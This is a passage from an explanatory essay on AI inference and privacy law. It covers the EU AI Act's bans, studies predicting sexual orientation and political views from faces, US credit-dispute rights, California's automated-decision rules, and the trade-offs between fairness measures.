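| Race, politics, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, and some police uses | The same traits inferred from other data, such as Likes |

Under the first ban, police can't use AI to give a man a burglary risk score based only on his debts, his address and the number of children he has. They may use it to help assess his involvement in a burglary if they have found his fingerprints at the scene. The word "solely" greatly limits the ban. If a system that predicts reoffending also relies on something other than profiling, the Act treats it as high-risk rather than forbidden, so a police force might avoid the ban by adding a relevant conviction to the system's inputs.

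The Act's preamble justifies the ban on emotion recognition partly by its unreliability. Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the research on faces and found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when angry. People also scowl when concentrating, so a system that infers anger from scowls could misclassify a pupil who is concentrating. The preamble also calls such systems intrusive and refers to the imbalance of power at work and in schools, and more accurate software would not remove either objection.

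Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine companies that break the bans up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment software, require providers to test accuracy, examine their data for bias and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but on 29 June 2026 the Council adopted a separate Omnibus on AI that postponed them to December 2027 for these uses (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Although the three bans still apply, Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the postponement of the high-risk rules has been in force since July.

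### Sexual orientation from faces

*Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) describes the best-known example of what the biometric ban forbids. The researchers used 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white Americans aged 18 to 40 from a dating website, and labelled each person's orientation by the gender of the partners they were looking for. Existing face recognition software turned each face into 4,096 numbers. As in the study of Facebook Likes, which Kosinski had also led, the researchers compressed these into fewer components and used logistic regression to predict orientation.

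Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model identified the gay man 81 per cent of the time, rising to 91 per cent with five photographs of each. The figures for women were 71 and 83 per cent. Human judges, who saw one photograph of each person, scored 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women. When Wang and Kosinski simulated a more realistic group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men the model ranked most likely to be gay were gay. A government that detained those 100 men would detain 53 straight men and miss 23 gay men.

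Wang and Kosinski suggested that the model was partly detecting facial features shaped by hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) offered a simpler explanation in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore glasses, make-up and facial hair. Straight men also seemed more likely to take selfies from below, which makes the jaw look bigger, while straight women seemed more likely to take them from above. Answers to a few yes-or-no questions about appearance could identify lesbians nearly as well as the model did from one photograph.

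John Leuner (2019) tested both explanations in *A Replication Study*, using 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. He repeated the original method and also tried photographs blurred until little remained but colour and brightness.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |
| Wang and Kosinski, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Leuner, same method | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner, blurred photographs | 63% | 72% |

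Leuner confirmed that such photographs reveal something about sexual orientation, although his model did worse on men and better on women. Deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair or camera angle made little difference to his models' predictions, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' explanation. But the models predicted nearly as well from blurred photographs, which can hardly show the shape of a jaw. Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from faces and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

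Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) tested how well an algorithm could predict political views, another trait covered by the ban, from photographs when researchers controlled how people presented themselves. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions and standard lighting. After allowing for age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated with the participants' political views at 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Human judges did about as well.

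The cause affects who is at risk, though it matters less to a gay man whom the model exposes than to scientists. If the model relies mainly on how people present themselves on dating websites, it may fail on a passport photograph or on someone who takes care to hide their orientation. When Wang and Kosinski tested photographs of gay men from Facebook against those of straight men from the dating website, accuracy fell to 74 per cent. But the gay men in that test had disclosed their orientation, as in the study of Likes. The AI Act's ban does not depend on the cause, because it applies however accurate the system is.

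### Disputing a record in the United States

American federal law has given people strong rights over records since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If Anna disputes the missed payment, the credit agency must investigate, usually within 30 days, and delete the entry if it can't verify it. A lender that refuses her because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied it. An employer must give a job applicant a copy of a background check before rejecting her because of it, so that she can point out errors such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name.

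These rights matter because the records are often wrong. In a study for the Federal Trade Commission (2012), 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with an expert's help. About one in five had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute, and one in 20 had a correction large enough that they might get a cheaper loan.

The Act gives Beth less protection. Its general right to see one's file doesn't cover "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors", though separate rules let people see their credit scores and the main factors behind them. Another federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Beth can dispute any false entry that went into her score, but she has nothing to dispute if all the entries are right.

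California's new rules on automated decisions regulate the process instead. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the main requirements. A business that uses technology to make decisions about someone's job, housing, education, healthcare or finances must tell the person beforehand and, if asked, explain the system's logic and how it produced their result. The person can often opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For some hiring and admissions decisions, the business can also refuse an opt-out if its system works for its purpose and doesn't discriminate.

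The rules apply whether the computer looked up a record or predicted a default, but they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a manager makes the final decision, provided the manager understands the score, considers other information and can overrule the score. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data already covered by federal laws on banking and credit reports, so the rules may not help Beth with an ordinary bank loan.

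### Whether fairness and accuracy are enough

Most of these rules would work equally well without the distinction between inference and aggregation. Discrimination law forbids an employer from rejecting an applicant for being pregnant, however the employer found out. The law can require a company to test an unreliable model, just as it can require a credit agency to verify a debt. On this view, Beth's refusal was either fair or unfair, and calling the prediction a privacy violation adds nothing to that assessment.

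That is a plausible view of lending. Someone who asks for a loan expects the lender to estimate whether she will repay, and a refusal based on a bad estimate harms her mainly because the estimate is bad. But fairness rules don't always give a single answer. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and a model flags 80 per cent of those who would default and 10 per cent of those who would repay.

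| | Would default | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| Group B | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The model meets one standard of fairness, since it makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but most of the people it flags in group B would have repaid, unlike those in group A. The bank could make the flags equally reliable by using a stricter threshold for group B, but then the error rates would differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that when base rates differ, no score can satisfy several such standards at once, except in special cases. Somebody has to choose between the standards, and a theory of privacy wouldn't make that choice easier.

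Fairness and accuracy explain the AI Act's bans less well. If a school used cameras to detect boredom, judged every pupil correctly and treated them all alike, it would still break the law. In the preamble, legislators object to the intrusion itself, though the text also partly supports the view that they banned such systems because schools would misuse them or because the systems don't work. Requiring a system that detects sexual orientation to be more accurate would only expose more gay people.

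The customers who typed in lower case are a harder example. The prediction was about as accurate as a credit agency's score, and it might pass a test for discrimination. A customer could still object that she didn't know the shop was judging her typing, but she could make the same objection if the shop had secretly bought a list of her unpaid bills.
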